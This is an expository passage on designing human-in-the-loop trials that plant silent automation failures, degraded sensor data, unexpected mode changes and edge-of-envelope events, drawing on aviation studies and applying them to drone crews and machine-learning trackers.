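Two research groups in the 1970s tested whether pilots flying by hand notice failures that a working autopilot might hide, and they reached opposite results (Gawron, 2019, *Is Something Wrong?*). Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots fly simulated landings with no outside view, controlling both axes, one axis, or neither by hand. The pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were controlling by hand, and they missed failures only on those axes.

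Kessel and Wickens, at the University of Illinois, used a simpler task. Participants kept a marker on a moving target, or watched an automatic controller do so, and pulled a trigger when they noticed a change in how the marker responded to control. Those who steered noticed sooner. Removing the stick's resistance did not worsen detection, although Kessel and Wickens had thought the advantage came from the feel of the stick. In a later experiment, mental arithmetic hindered people who watched, while a second tracking task hindered people who steered. This suggests that steering and watching draw on different mental capacities, so neither is necessarily better in general.

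To reconcile the conflicting results, Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling by hand helps a person detect a failure if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise it only adds work. On this account, a pilot hovering in calm air should notice a sluggish control sooner when flying by hand, but a pilot fighting gusts on an instrument approach should notice a frozen altimeter sooner with the autopilot engaged. The tracking task met both conditions, and the landing task probably left the pilots too little spare attention.

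Some of the results from Vreuls and colleagues fit this account. Pilots who flew one axis by hand were worse at noticing failed displays than pilots who monitored a full autopilot, and pilots cannot feel a failed display through the controls. The comparison is confounded, however, because pilots flew by hand only after an autopilot failure, so the display failure was always their second failure on that approach.

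*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Twenty airline pilots faced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, each once while flying manually and once on autopilot. The engine failure showed on a gauge, and pilots took about 20 seconds to detect it in either mode. No display showed the ice, and pilots took an average of 70 seconds to notice it when flying manually and 78 seconds on autopilot. This difference was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.058$).

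Rouse's proposal predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin, and the planted problems were aircraft faults that the autopilot masked. Flying by hand also had a drawback that Rouse did not mention. Two pilots seem to have corrected for the ice without realising it, and found out only when the aircraft began to stall. When the autopilot was on, it moved the control column as it corrected for the ice, and pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem 23 seconds sooner than those who didn't. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have noticed sooner because they were more watchful.

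Rouse's proposal also leaves out operators' reliance on automation. Gawron reports that people doing a task much like Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they handled the engines themselves, but under 40 percent when automation did, although the automation should have reduced their workload. A trial that tests whether a crew will notice a silent failure should therefore let the crew use the automation as they would in service, including where they keep their hands.

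### Planting failures in flight

Flight testers inject autopilot failures in real aircraft too, but mainly to find out whether a pilot would have enough time to recover. The test pilot usually knows a failure is coming, so to simulate the slower reaction of a surprised pilot, he or she waits for a fixed period after the autopilot starts to malfunction before recovering. The team then measures how far the aircraft has strayed.

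Beringer and Harris describe the practice for small civil aircraft in the 1990s. The testers drove a control motor at its maximum rate, allowed one second for the pilot to recognise the failure, and then imposed a delay of three seconds, or one second on an automatic approach. The aircraft was not allowed to bank more than 60 degrees or put undue loads on its structure. At 15 degrees per second, an aircraft reaches that limit in exactly four seconds:

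$$15 \times (1 + 3) = 60$$

In the simulator, half the pilots disconnected a runaway roll motor within 3.1 seconds, but the slowest took 42.8. Most had steered against the roll before disconnecting, so the aircraft seldom reached 60 degrees of bank. A four-second allowance looks defensible for such a violent failure, but it suits quiet failures poorly because it is counted only from when the pilot recognises the problem. FAA test staff told Beringer and Harris about autopilots that failed certification after planted malfunctions went unnoticed until someone on board pointed them out.

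The origin of the three-second figure is unclear. Two authors quoted by Beringer and Harris could find no study to support it in 1983, while FAA staff thought it came from tests of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in the 1960s. The military requirements cited by Mansur and Schroeder use similar periods, with the controls left free after a failure for at least two seconds in an aeroplane and for three seconds in the Black Hawk and Apache helicopters. During that time, the aircraft may not roll faster than 10 degrees per second or change its vertical acceleration by more than 0.5 g. For the helicopters, the rotation limit also covers pitch and yaw.

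Some such delay is necessary because test pilots are not typical pilots. Zheng, Lu and colleagues found in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences* that test pilots took 23 seconds on average to react to unreliable airspeed readings, while airline pilots took 43. A fixed delay, though, assumes how long the crew will take to respond, which a human-in-the-loop trial is meant to measure. An aircraft that passes can tolerate four seconds of inaction, but it remains unknown whether its crew would act within that time, or at all.

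### The failure-transient scale

Testers also ask pilots to rate the transient, the sudden motion that follows a failure. Hindson, Eshow and Schroeder (1990), in *A pilot rating scale for evaluating failure transients*, developed a scale for rating its effects on safety and on what the pilot has to do to recover. They applied the scale, in a simulator and in flight, to hard-overs that might occur in the digital flight controls of a Black Hawk research helicopter. They combined the results with existing airworthiness criteria to derive reliability targets for the controls.

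The scale has Army as well as NASA origins, although the catalogue entry for the paper lists only NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Preliminary Design Features of the RASCAL*, Aiken, Jacobsen and colleagues (1992) place Eshow at the US Army Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, on the same site, and say that the Army lent NASA the helicopter. Schroeder was at the same directorate in 1988, when he and Mansur published what looks like the scale's forerunner. Kalinowski and Tucker took up the scale again in 2006, in *In-Flight Validation of a Pilot Rating Scale for Evaluating Failure Transients*.

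Mansur and Schroeder's version is a decision tree. The pilot says whether recovery was possible, then whether the failure endangered the aircraft during the recovery, then whether the recovery took noticeable effort. The answers determine a letter rating, from A for the mildest failures to H for those the pilot could not recover from. The scale uses letters to avoid confusion with the numbers of the Cooper-Harper scale, the standard rating of how easily an aircraft handles. The pilots in that study gave both ratings because a mild failure may still leave the aircraft hard to fly.

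The scale suits hard-overs, which the pilot is certain to notice, but it can mislead when a failure is silent. The Army pilot who did not notice the vertical failure rated it A, the best possible score, although an unnoticed descent close to the ground can kill. Testers therefore need to record separately whether the pilot noticed the failure, and treat a good rating for an unnoticed failure as a warning.

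Designers may make a similar mistake when they divide work between people and machines. For the research Black Hawk, Aiken and colleagues wanted automatic monitors to catch hard-overs within about a tenth of a second, and left most milder faults to a safety pilot. That is reasonable when the pilot's whole job is to watch the controls, but an operator who also has a mission to run is likely to miss those milder faults.

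### What makes a silent-failure test fair

A failure counts as missed only if the operator had something to notice. A passive failure in smooth air has no visible effect, so testers need a disturbance, such as the light turbulence that Vreuls and colleagues used. Testers can check whether the failure was noticeable by replaying the run to a few operators who know that it contains one. If most of them cannot find it, the crew's miss is evidence about the display and only weak evidence about the crew.

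Testers also need to record when the automation failed and, often, when the cue became visible. In the engine failure that van den Eijkel and colleagues injected, the pressure gauge began to fall at once, but engine speed did not drop for about 30 seconds. If testers measured response time from the failure, a pilot who watched only engine speed would seem about 30 seconds slower than he was. Recording both times also lets testers discount responses that come before any cue, like the 0.3-second reaction to the pitch drift.

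Finally, the consequence of a failure must not reveal it at once, or everybody "detects" the failure and the trial measures only recovery. In the icing runs, the aircraft began to stall after about 90 seconds. Van den Eijkel and colleagues report that pilots detected every problem eventually, but eight pilots on autopilot and two flying by hand noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall. If those count as misses, the miss rates are 40 percent and 10 percent, a much starker contrast than the eight-second difference between the averages. With 20 pilots the rates are still uncertain, but they are closer to what a tester wants to know.

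### A tracker that reports an old position

Modern military software can fail in ways that make all these requirements hard to meet. Suppose the drone's crew uses a machine-learning tracker to follow a truck, and a map shows the truck's position with a confidence score. The truck drives under trees and the tracker gets no new sightings, but the symbol stays on the map at 94 percent confidence. The score may reflect only how much the last clear image looked like a truck. This is in effect a passive failure, but the display still looks normal. Testers can inject this failure by blocking new sightings from reaching the tracker, provided earlier component tests have shown that the real tracker can behave this way.

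Whether the operator has anything to notice depends on the truck. If it has parked under the trees, the old position is still correct. If it drives on at 10 metres per second, the symbol is 600 metres out after a minute. Some trackers instead move the symbol along at the truck's last known speed and direction, so the error stays near zero until the truck turns. If it turns right at a junction while the symbol goes straight on, they separate at

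$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14 \text{ metres per second}$$

If the tracker's normal error is up to 30 metres, its position for the truck becomes clearly wrong about two seconds after the turn, no matter how long ago it lost the truck. Testers need a satellite-navigation logger on the truck to establish this. They should record when the tracker last detected the truck, when the error exceeded its normal range, and when the operator could first have seen evidence of the error.

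An operator who sees only the map gets no such evidence, which would make the test unfair. The testers could leave a wide camera view on a second screen, showing the truck coming out of the trees well away from its marked position. The tracker must not aim that camera, because the view would soon show an empty road and reveal the failure. Beringer and Harris's pilots had the opposite difficulty with the drifting attitude indicator, because the instrument they would normally have checked was the one giving the autopilot false readings. A faint horizon between the cloud layers helped them.

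To give the failure a consequence, the crew could radio the truck's position to a patrol every five minutes. Testers playing the patrol would acknowledge each report without comment, since replying that the road was empty would end the test. The trial would record the crew's errors until a set time, perhaps ten minutes after the turn.

The testers should also score correcting the position separately from recognising that the tracker failed. An operator who says that the tracker has lost the truck has noticed the failure, but another may spot the truck on the second screen and move the symbol without saying anything. An operator who moves the symbol without recognising the failure has no reason to doubt the next stale position. Beringer and Harris's pilots showed a similar delay between correction and recognition. They took 22 seconds on average to level the wings after the attitude indicator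 failed, but 59 seconds to identify the instrument as the cause.

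## Degraded sensors, unexpected mode changes and situations at the edge of the envelope

The tracker that kept a truck's old position on the map was working with stale data. Sensors can also degrade through loss, noise or bias. A lost sensor delivers nothing. A noisy one delivers readings that scatter around the true value, and a biased one delivers readings that all err in the same direction. Stale data was right when the sensor took it, but it reaches the operator late or stays on the screen after the situation has changed. A simple model of a reading $z$ at time $t$ covers everything except loss:

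$$z(t) = x(t - \tau) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the true value, $\tau$ is the delay, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that differs from one reading to the next.

Testers need to decide whether they are injecting random error, bias or delay, because the right response differs. If a hovering drone's position readings have a random error of 20 metres, averaging 16 independent readings reduces the error to $20/\sqrt{16} = 5$ metres. Averaging does not reduce a 20-metre bias, and since the readings agree with one another, the crew can find it only by comparing them with something else, such as a landmark. Delay can mislead even a crew that makes this comparison. If readings arrive two seconds late, a drone flying at 30 metres per second is 60 metres ahead of its symbol on the map, but when the crew stops the drone to check its position, the symbol catches up and looks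 correct.

### When a sensor is only partly wrong

When a sensor dies and the crew knows it, they have to fall back on whatever is left. When it gets worse but keeps working, they must judge how much it is still worth. Suppose that satellite navigation normally gives the drone's position to within 5 metres, and that the crew can also work it out from landmarks in the video to within 20 metres. If the two errors are random and independent, the best estimate is a weighted average in which satellite navigation gets the weight

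$$w = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the satellite error and $\sigma_L$ the landmark error. In good conditions $w$ is $400/425 \approx 0.94$, so the crew can more or less forget about the landmarks. Then jamming makes the satellite readings noisier. The table gives the error of the final estimate, in metres, for three ways of responding.

| Satellite error | Trust it as before | Weigh it correctly | Ignore it |
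|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 40 | 37.7 | 17.9 | 20 |

At 40 metres, a crew that switches satellite navigation off does almost as well as one that weighs it perfectly. At 20 metres, ignoring it and trusting it as before are about equally bad, and both are clearly worse than weighing it. Crews don't calculate weights, but deciding how often to look at the landmarks has much the same effect. A trial that injects only total loss doesn't require that decision. Armed forces have a particular reason to inject partial degradation, because an opponent can choose how strongly to jam a signal. An opponent can also send false signals, which produces a bias. The formula doesn't help in that case, and the crew has to reject the source altogether.

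Total loss is the easier problem only if the crew notices it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, simulated a loss that pilots found surprisingly hard to notice. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument.

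Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking straight at the display. An airliner on approach typically sinks at about 700 feet per minute, so a descent from 3,000 feet lasts a little over four minutes, and a delay like that would use up most of it. Sarter and Woods did not time the responses, so the length of the delay is an observer's impression, and they give no miss rate. They concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault. A red cross over the dead instrument would probably have made the same loss obvious, so testers who plant a "loss of a sensor" should report what the display did as well as what the sensor did.

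Many pilots also didn't know what the loss meant. Only 54 percent could describe its consequences at that height, and 15 percent knew that a loss below 1,500 feet would have different effects, including the autopilots disconnecting. (Twenty pilots cannot produce a figure of 54 percent. Seven out of 13 can, so it seems that not everyone answered.)

### One input, different effects

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with an input. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the machine is in another. On the 737, the effect of pulling back the thrust levers during take-off depends on the autothrottle's mode. Early in the take-off run, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back at 40 knots to abandon the take-off, they advance again unless the pilot also disconnects the autothrottle. From 64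 knots onwards, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

Aircraft automation also changes modes without a command from the pilot, for example on reaching a target altitude or when the speed gets too low. If a pilot asks a 737 for too steep a climb, the automation abandons the requested climb rate to protect the airspeed. An unexpected mode change therefore tests what researchers call mode awareness, which is whether the crew knows what the automation is doing and can predict what it will do next. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the airline accident that people most often cite for drawing attention to the problem is the April 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 on approach to Nagoya, Japan. A pilot had triggered the go-around mode by mistake, and the crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up.

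Sarter and Woods designed their flight to expose gaps in mode awareness and published a journal version of the experiment in 1994. Fourteen of the pilots had flown automated cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were just finishing their training for the 737-300. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the participant did on a sheet of possible courses of events. The flight took about an hour and included routine and unusual tasks. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks.

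The best-known result comes from asking each of the 20 pilots, just before take-off, how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them remembered it when prompted, and another two were unsure but said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who got it right, one did not know why the step mattered.

However, this and the other six items on the list were questions about what the automation would do or how the pilot would respond, even though one followed a real planted failure. The answers measure knowledge, and a pilot who forgets the autothrottle in conversation might still feel the levers creeping forward and grab them. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the movement would react that way, but they could have found out only by ordering an actual abort at 40 knots.

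The pilots' behavior in flight is better evidence, though less dramatic. Eight of the 20 switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Seven at some point entered new targets into the system but forgot to switch on a mode that would use them. This forgetting was much more common among trainees (five of six) than experienced pilots (two of 14). The difference was smaller for misunderstanding the approach mode (three of six against five of 14), although with groups this small the comparison is rough. Military crews often get new software before anyone has 1,000 hours on it, so the trainees may be the better guide to an early operational test.

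Sarter and Woods also introduced a genuine mode change. During a climb, the instructor pulled on the control column, which took the autopilot out of its climb mode and made it hold whatever rate of climb the pull had produced. The participant had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. This event is not among the seven that most pilots struggled with, possibly because participants could see the instructor pull the column. A mode change that nobody in the cockpit caused would be a harder test.

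The questions uncovered ignorance that ordinary flying conceals. A pilot can get by for years with a few well-practised modes because situations that require the others are rare. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Surveys had suggested fewer problems, presumably because people can't report gaps they are unaware of. A questionnaire for drone crews would have the same limitation, which is a good reason to plant mode changes instead of just asking about them.

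### What pilots look at and what they take in

A pilot who understands every mode still has to notice which one is active. Many Boeing aircraft briefly display a green box around the name of a new mode, but Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the changes. In the studies pooled by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed a similar share, 39 percent, of unexpected events inside the cockpit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most mode changes are routine steps that the pilot has set up in advance, and missing one of those may do no harm.

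Eye tracking helps explain why pilots miss mode changes. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several awkward events involving the automation. The pilots watched basic flight parameters far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode display but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

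That last finding limits what testers can conclude from eye movements. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites Sarter and colleagues' result as a warning and adds that an operator can also know something without having looked directly at it. It recommends combining eye tracking with other measures, such as the operator's own account and control inputs. In a trial with a planted mode change, a crew that never looked at the mode display and a crew that looked but misunderstood it may end up in the same trouble. Moving the display might help the first crew but probably not the second.

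A planted mode change, like a silent failure, should not be obvious at once. These pilots would probably have noticed a quick change in speed or height on the instruments they were already watching. Suppose the drone is on a straight leg when the autopilot switches from following the route to holding its heading. The drone stays on course until the next turn. If that turn is 3.6 kilometres away and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the crew has 120 seconds in which the mode label is the main clue.

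### A planner that took the forecast as certain

At the edge of the operating envelope, the automation works as designed, but its model of the world no longer matches the actual conditions. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) argue in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that this problem arises because designers cannot anticipate every situation in which people will use a system. Injecting an event of this kind tests whether operators notice a situation that the designers did not account for.

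The same three researchers had tested this on airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty pilots used a computer to reroute flights around bad weather, with two screens showing a map, current weather, a one-hour forecast, and figures for fuel and time. Ten could only sketch routes for the computer to evaluate. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The other ten had both of these functions, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. All 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order.

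The planted event was the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered across the route. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When set to allow no turbulence or rain, it chose an eastern route that was clear on the forecast map but ran between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have grown together. When set to allow light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed a more sensible western route. The automatic suggestion used the stricter setting, so it was the more dangerous plan.

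Some invented numbers show what the computer was leaving out. Suppose a route passes 20 kilometres from a storm on either side, and each storm may end up nearer or farther than forecast, with a standard deviation of 20 kilometres. Each has about a 16 percent chance of reaching the route. If the storms move independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.84^2 \approx 0.29$$

The computer would calculate this risk as zero, but an experienced pilot should know without calculating it that there is some risk.

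| Version of the planner | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored clearly different routes in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, state that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is four pilots against one. Suppose the design made no difference, and five of these 20 pilots would have picked the eastern route whichever version they used. The chance that at least four of the five would land in the automatic group is

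$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{5}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{2352}{15504} \approx 0.15$$

A difference this large could easily be due to chance, so the numbers for this case alone are weak evidence that the automatic suggestion caused the bad choices.

The first case makes it more believable. The computer's suggestion in that case was reasonable, and nine of ten pilots took it in each of the two groups that could get suggestions. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, while six chose one that stayed farther from the storm. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.004$). To draw the next leg of the route, the sketchers had to zoom in on where it passed closest to the storm, and several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Most of the others looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. There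 is good evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots examine and choose, and weaker evidence that a bad suggestion leads to bad choices.

In the third case, the pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more alternatives than anyone else, so "overreliance" describes their behavior poorly. Several of them built the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast along its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other option in mind, so they went back to the eastern route without giving it the same scrutiny. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route after all. So did the only sketcher who chose the eastern route, who had reached it unaided by picking one waypoint at a time. Layton and colleagues learned this by asking the pilots to think aloud. A trial that recorded only the final choice, or only whether pilots had considered alternatives,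 would have missed it.

Some pilots also consulted the forecast map when planning the first minutes of the flight, for which they needed the current weather. They didn't seem to know which map was on the screen. The experimenters had not planted this error, and the display was working normally. The information was accurate but for a later time than the pilots needed, whereas stale data describes an earlier time.

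Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm into headwinds, which took about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes than going north. Three of the four had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher went east around the weather and burned 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. If the researchers had stopped after two cases, the automatic version would probably have looked like the best of the three, because they needed a case at the edge of the envelope to find its drawback. They needed the other cases to see that removing the suggestions had drawbacks too.

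The experiment took place at a desk, with no aircraft to fly, no colleague to object and little time pressure. It also used a simple optimiser, and a modern planner could take forecast uncertainty into account. But any planner leaves something out. A military route planner might treat the last reported positions of enemy radars as certain, and a route between two of them would look as safe on the map as the one between the storms.

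### Searching for the edge

Layton and colleagues could plant the third case because they knew their program ignored uncertainty in the forecast. But they did not foresee that the first case would also depend on that uncertainty, and the sketchers' caution surprised them. They noted that they had made the same oversight as their pilots. If designers can miss the limits of a program whose rules they wrote, they have little chance of finding by hand the limits of one that learned from examples.

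Engineers can often write down a conventional system's limits, such as a maximum wind speed for landing, but nobody does this for image-recognition software that has learned from examples. Its behaviour depends on what its training pictures contained, and sometimes on details that no person would think to list. The software may handle dust, low sun and tarpaulin-covered trucks separately but fail when all three occur together, because few training pictures combined them. The Department of Defense guidebook lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the main difficulties of testing AI components. Testing every combination is infeasible. Ten conditions with five levels each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, which would take more than 18 years to simulate at one run per minute.

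The guidebook's methods for planning tests include automated outlier search and boundary testing, in which a program chooses the runs. If dust is the only condition varied, and the vehicle-marking software works in clear air (0 on a dust scale) but fails in the thickest dust (100), the program first tries 50. It then tries 75 if the software worked, or 25 if it failed. Each run halves the interval containing the point where the software starts to fail, so seven runs locate that point to within $100/2^7 \approx 0.8$ points on the scale, whereas testing every point would take about a hundred runs.

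When many conditions vary, the edge becomes a surface, and halving is no longer enough. The program instead scores a spread of simulated missions and uses the scores to fit a rough map of how performance depends on the conditions. It then runs more missions where neighbouring ones had very different results, and some in regions it has barely explored, because learned software can fail in isolated pockets far from the main edge. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory for testing autonomous vehicles, works along these lines, searching for places where a small change in the scenario makes a large difference to the vehicle's performance.

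Those places are good candidates for planted events, but a tester can't simply present a crew with the worst result. Some failures are caused by the simulator, for instance because its artificial dust differs from real dust in ways that affect the software. Others require conditions that will never occur together in service, or give the operators no way to detect the problem. A search may produce hundreds of candidates, and people who know the mission have to choose the few worth a crew's time.

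The choice of score matters even more. If a search program had scored the flight planner's routes against the forecast, the eastern route would have received a perfect score because it was clear on the forecast map. To expose the weakness, the program would have had to score each route against many possible versions of the weather. A search can find the limits of the automation's model only if someone thinks to include in the simulation what that model leaves out.

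A boundary search is also useful in trials with people because it finds pairs of nearly identical missions on opposite sides of the edge. Testers could give half the crews a mission at 48 on the dust scale, where the software marks nearly every truck, and the other half the same mission at 52, where it marks hardly any. The two videos look much the same to the operators, so if the crews at 52 find far fewer trucks, they were probably relying on the marks.

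## Building an event into a realistic scenario

Testers have to decide what they want to learn about the crew from a planted event and where in the mission it should occur, whether the idea for it came from a search program or from people who know the mission. Foyle and Hooey describe a four-step method for doing this. They used it in two NASA taxiing simulations that tested displays that help pilots find their way around an airport in poor visibility.

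The testers first choose which interactions between people and technology to examine closely. Focus groups of experts and future users list possible problems in four classes and rate how critical each one is. The classes are unexpected changes in the environment or in operations, interactions with other people, interactions with other equipment, and failures of the system under test. Engineers working alone would probably think mostly of the last class.

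Next, the testers identify the psychological construct behind the critical problems, meaning the mental process or habit that could lead people to fail, such as complacency. Several problems on the list may share a construct, so one event can represent them all. The testers then design that event and decide what to measure. If they write a script directly from a fault without identifying the construct, they won't know what a crew's failure is evidence of.

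In the third step, the testers rate the event's disruptiveness as low, moderate or high. They consider how much it will change the participant's behaviour during the run, such as where a pilot looks, and how much it will affect later runs by damaging trust in the system or relations within the crew. Finally, they place the event in the test plan. Events of low or moderate disruptiveness can go among the ordinary runs, but a highly disruptive one must go in the participant's last run.

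### Four events on the taxiway

The two simulations supplied an example for each class.

| Class | Planted event | Constructs | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or operations | Unexpected stop lights on the taxiway | Awareness of the situation, capture of attention by the display | Moderate |
| Other people | Controller's clearance leads to the wrong concourse | Complacency, how thoroughly crews process a message | Low |
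| Other equipment | Crossing aircraft missing from the moving map | Complacency, trust, awareness of the situation | Moderate |
| System under test | Head-up display shows the captain a wrong route | Crew interaction, cross-checking of displays | High |

The stop lights come from an experiment in *HUD Symbology for Surface Operations* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2002). Twenty-seven pilots taxied around a simulated Dallas-Fort Worth airport with three designs of head-up display. Occasionally, a row of red lights appeared across the taxiway just after a turn, and the pilot had to stop at once. Pilots reacted most slowly with the design that made them keep two circles aligned, perhaps because the circles held their attention. Foyle and Hooey rated the event moderate because near-emergency braking leaves a pilot tense. They didn't rate it high because a pilot who missed the lights taxied over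 them with no consequence and no comment from the experimenters.

The other three events come from *Integration of Cockpit Displays for Surface Operations* (Hooey, Foyle and Andre, 2000). Eighteen airline crews each made 14 landings at a simulated Chicago O'Hare and taxied to the gate. In some runs the controller issued a clearance that contradicted itself, such as one for Concourse G with a route ending at Concourse E. Of the crews that received it as text while still in the air, only one detected the error. The event caused little disruption because the controller corrected the clearance after 45 seconds, and real controllers often amend clearances. This method is worth copying because the correction ended the event without revealing that it was staged.

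In the third event, a small aircraft crossed in front of the crew while the moving map showed all the traffic except that aircraft. Crews started braking later and braked harder (about 3.2 versus 2.8 metres per second squared) than in a matched event without the map, even though the event with the map always came second, when they might have been more alert. Foyle and Hooey considered the event highly disruptive within the run but only moderately disruptive overall, because pilots blamed the airport's surveillance radar, which has known gaps, and kept trusting the map.

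That rating seems to be based partly on hindsight. In the earlier paper, Hooey and colleagues say they put the event last because they expected it to lower trust in the map. No later runs used the map, so their only evidence that pilots still trusted it was the pilots' own explanations. A disruptiveness rating is a forecast, and testers can check it during rehearsals by adding a nominal run after the event and seeing whether people behave as they did before.

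The wrong route on the head-up display rated high on both counts. Only the captain could see it, so the two pilots might disagree, and the fault lay in the system they were being asked to trust. Seven of the 18 crews still made the correct turn. In all seven, the first officer was reading directions from the map to the captain. Five other crews left the correct route but recovered at once, and six followed the display until the controller had to re-route them.

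### Nominal runs as a control

Crews left their route in none of the nominal runs with the head-up display and map, compared with 22 percent of runs with paper charts and radio, so it is fairly safe to blame the wrong route for those 11 departures. A trial with only nominal runs would have been misleading because it would have recorded an error rate of zero with these displays.

Nominal runs also serve as a control. Foyle and Hooey compare a participant's nominal runs with the minutes just before the planted event. If performance is the same, the participant was on task, and whatever happens next is probably due to the event. A pilot who normally taxis at 15 knots but was moving at 8 before the stop lights appeared may have been lost or busy with a chart, so that pilot's reaction time is weak evidence about the display.

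"On task" here means behaving as usual, which isn't the same as being attentive. An operator who never checks a sensor in the nominal runs, and doesn't check it before the event either, still counts as on task. This is appropriate because the resulting miss reflects how the operator really uses the system. With a dozen participants, however, a statistical test may find no significant difference from normal behavior only because the data are noisy. Testers would do better to decide beforehand how large a departure from normal disqualifies a run.

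The same comparison also measures the size of the disruption. In Foyle and Hooey's illustration, a patch of fog slows taxiing from 15 knots to 12, a loss of 20 percent. The nominal figures must exclude disrupted runs. Foyle and colleagues left three of the seven runs with each display out of their averages for speed and accuracy, because those runs contained stop lights, a crossing aircraft or a change of route. They also used the same four sequences of turns with each display but placed them in otherwise different routes, so that they could compare the displays on identical turns without giving pilots the same route twice.

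### What to teach beforehand

Participants need training on a new system before the trial, and the testers have to decide whether to include the event in that training. Foyle and Hooey taught pilots about the stop lights, which were not standard. A pilot who had never seen them might not have known that they meant stop, and reaction times would then have included the time spent working out their meaning as well as the time taken to notice them. The researchers did not train pilots on the crossing aircraft, because every pilot knows to brake for one. They estimated that more than two or three such encounters in a day would have made pilots watch for crossing aircraft instead of taxiing normally. The pilots did see other traffic during training, so they knew that the simulation contained aircraft and what these looked like.

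Testers should teach participants only what they need to interpret the event and respond to it. If testers also teach the event itself, only its timing will be unexpected, which is acceptable for stop lights but would ruin a test of whether operators notice a failure they believe is impossible.

What the briefing says about the automation's reliability also matters. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) ran a simulated drone experiment, reported in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, in which they told some teams that their automated pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. After a series of planted failures, these teams rated their trust in it higher than teams with ordinary training did, at least on a single direct question, but they did not overcome significantly more of the failures. Even so, a tester who casually mentions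 that the software is "a bit buggy" has changed the conditions of the trial, so every crew should hear the same words.

### Triggers and hidden experimenters

A planted event has to happen at the right moment even though participants move at their own pace. If an intruding aircraft starts across the taxiway at minute six, it will pass well ahead of a slow pilot and behind a fast one. Foyle and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that adjusted the intruder's speed to the pilot's. The simplest rule of this kind makes both reach the crossing together:

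$$v_I = v_P \times \frac{d_I}{d_P}$$

Here $v_P$ and $d_P$ are the pilot's speed and distance from the crossing, and $v_I$ and $d_I$ are the intruder's. If the pilot is 150 metres away at 7.5 metres per second and the intruder is 100 metres away, the intruder must move at 5 metres per second to arrive at the same time, or slightly faster to cross in front. But if the pilot slows down a lot, so does the intruder, and the scene starts to look contrived.

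Even with the algorithm, the event did not run as planned for three pilots because of how they taxied just beforehand. All three were using the display with which pilots taxied slowest. If failures were equally likely with each of the three displays, there would be a one-in-nine chance of all three occurring with the same display, so this may be a coincidence. Still, a trigger that depends on participants' behaviour can fail more often with one design than another, which removes the most unusual runs from only one side of the comparison. Testers should report how many events were lost with each design, as Foyle and colleagues did.

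Other people in the scenario also need triggers. In the O'Hare simulation, one experimenter played the controllers and another played the pilots of all other aircraft. Software fed both of them teleprompter lines that matched the movement of the traffic, and it recorded when they spoke. The experimenters could also override the traffic to prevent unplanned near-collisions, which matters because an accidental surprise early in the day can spoil a planned one later.

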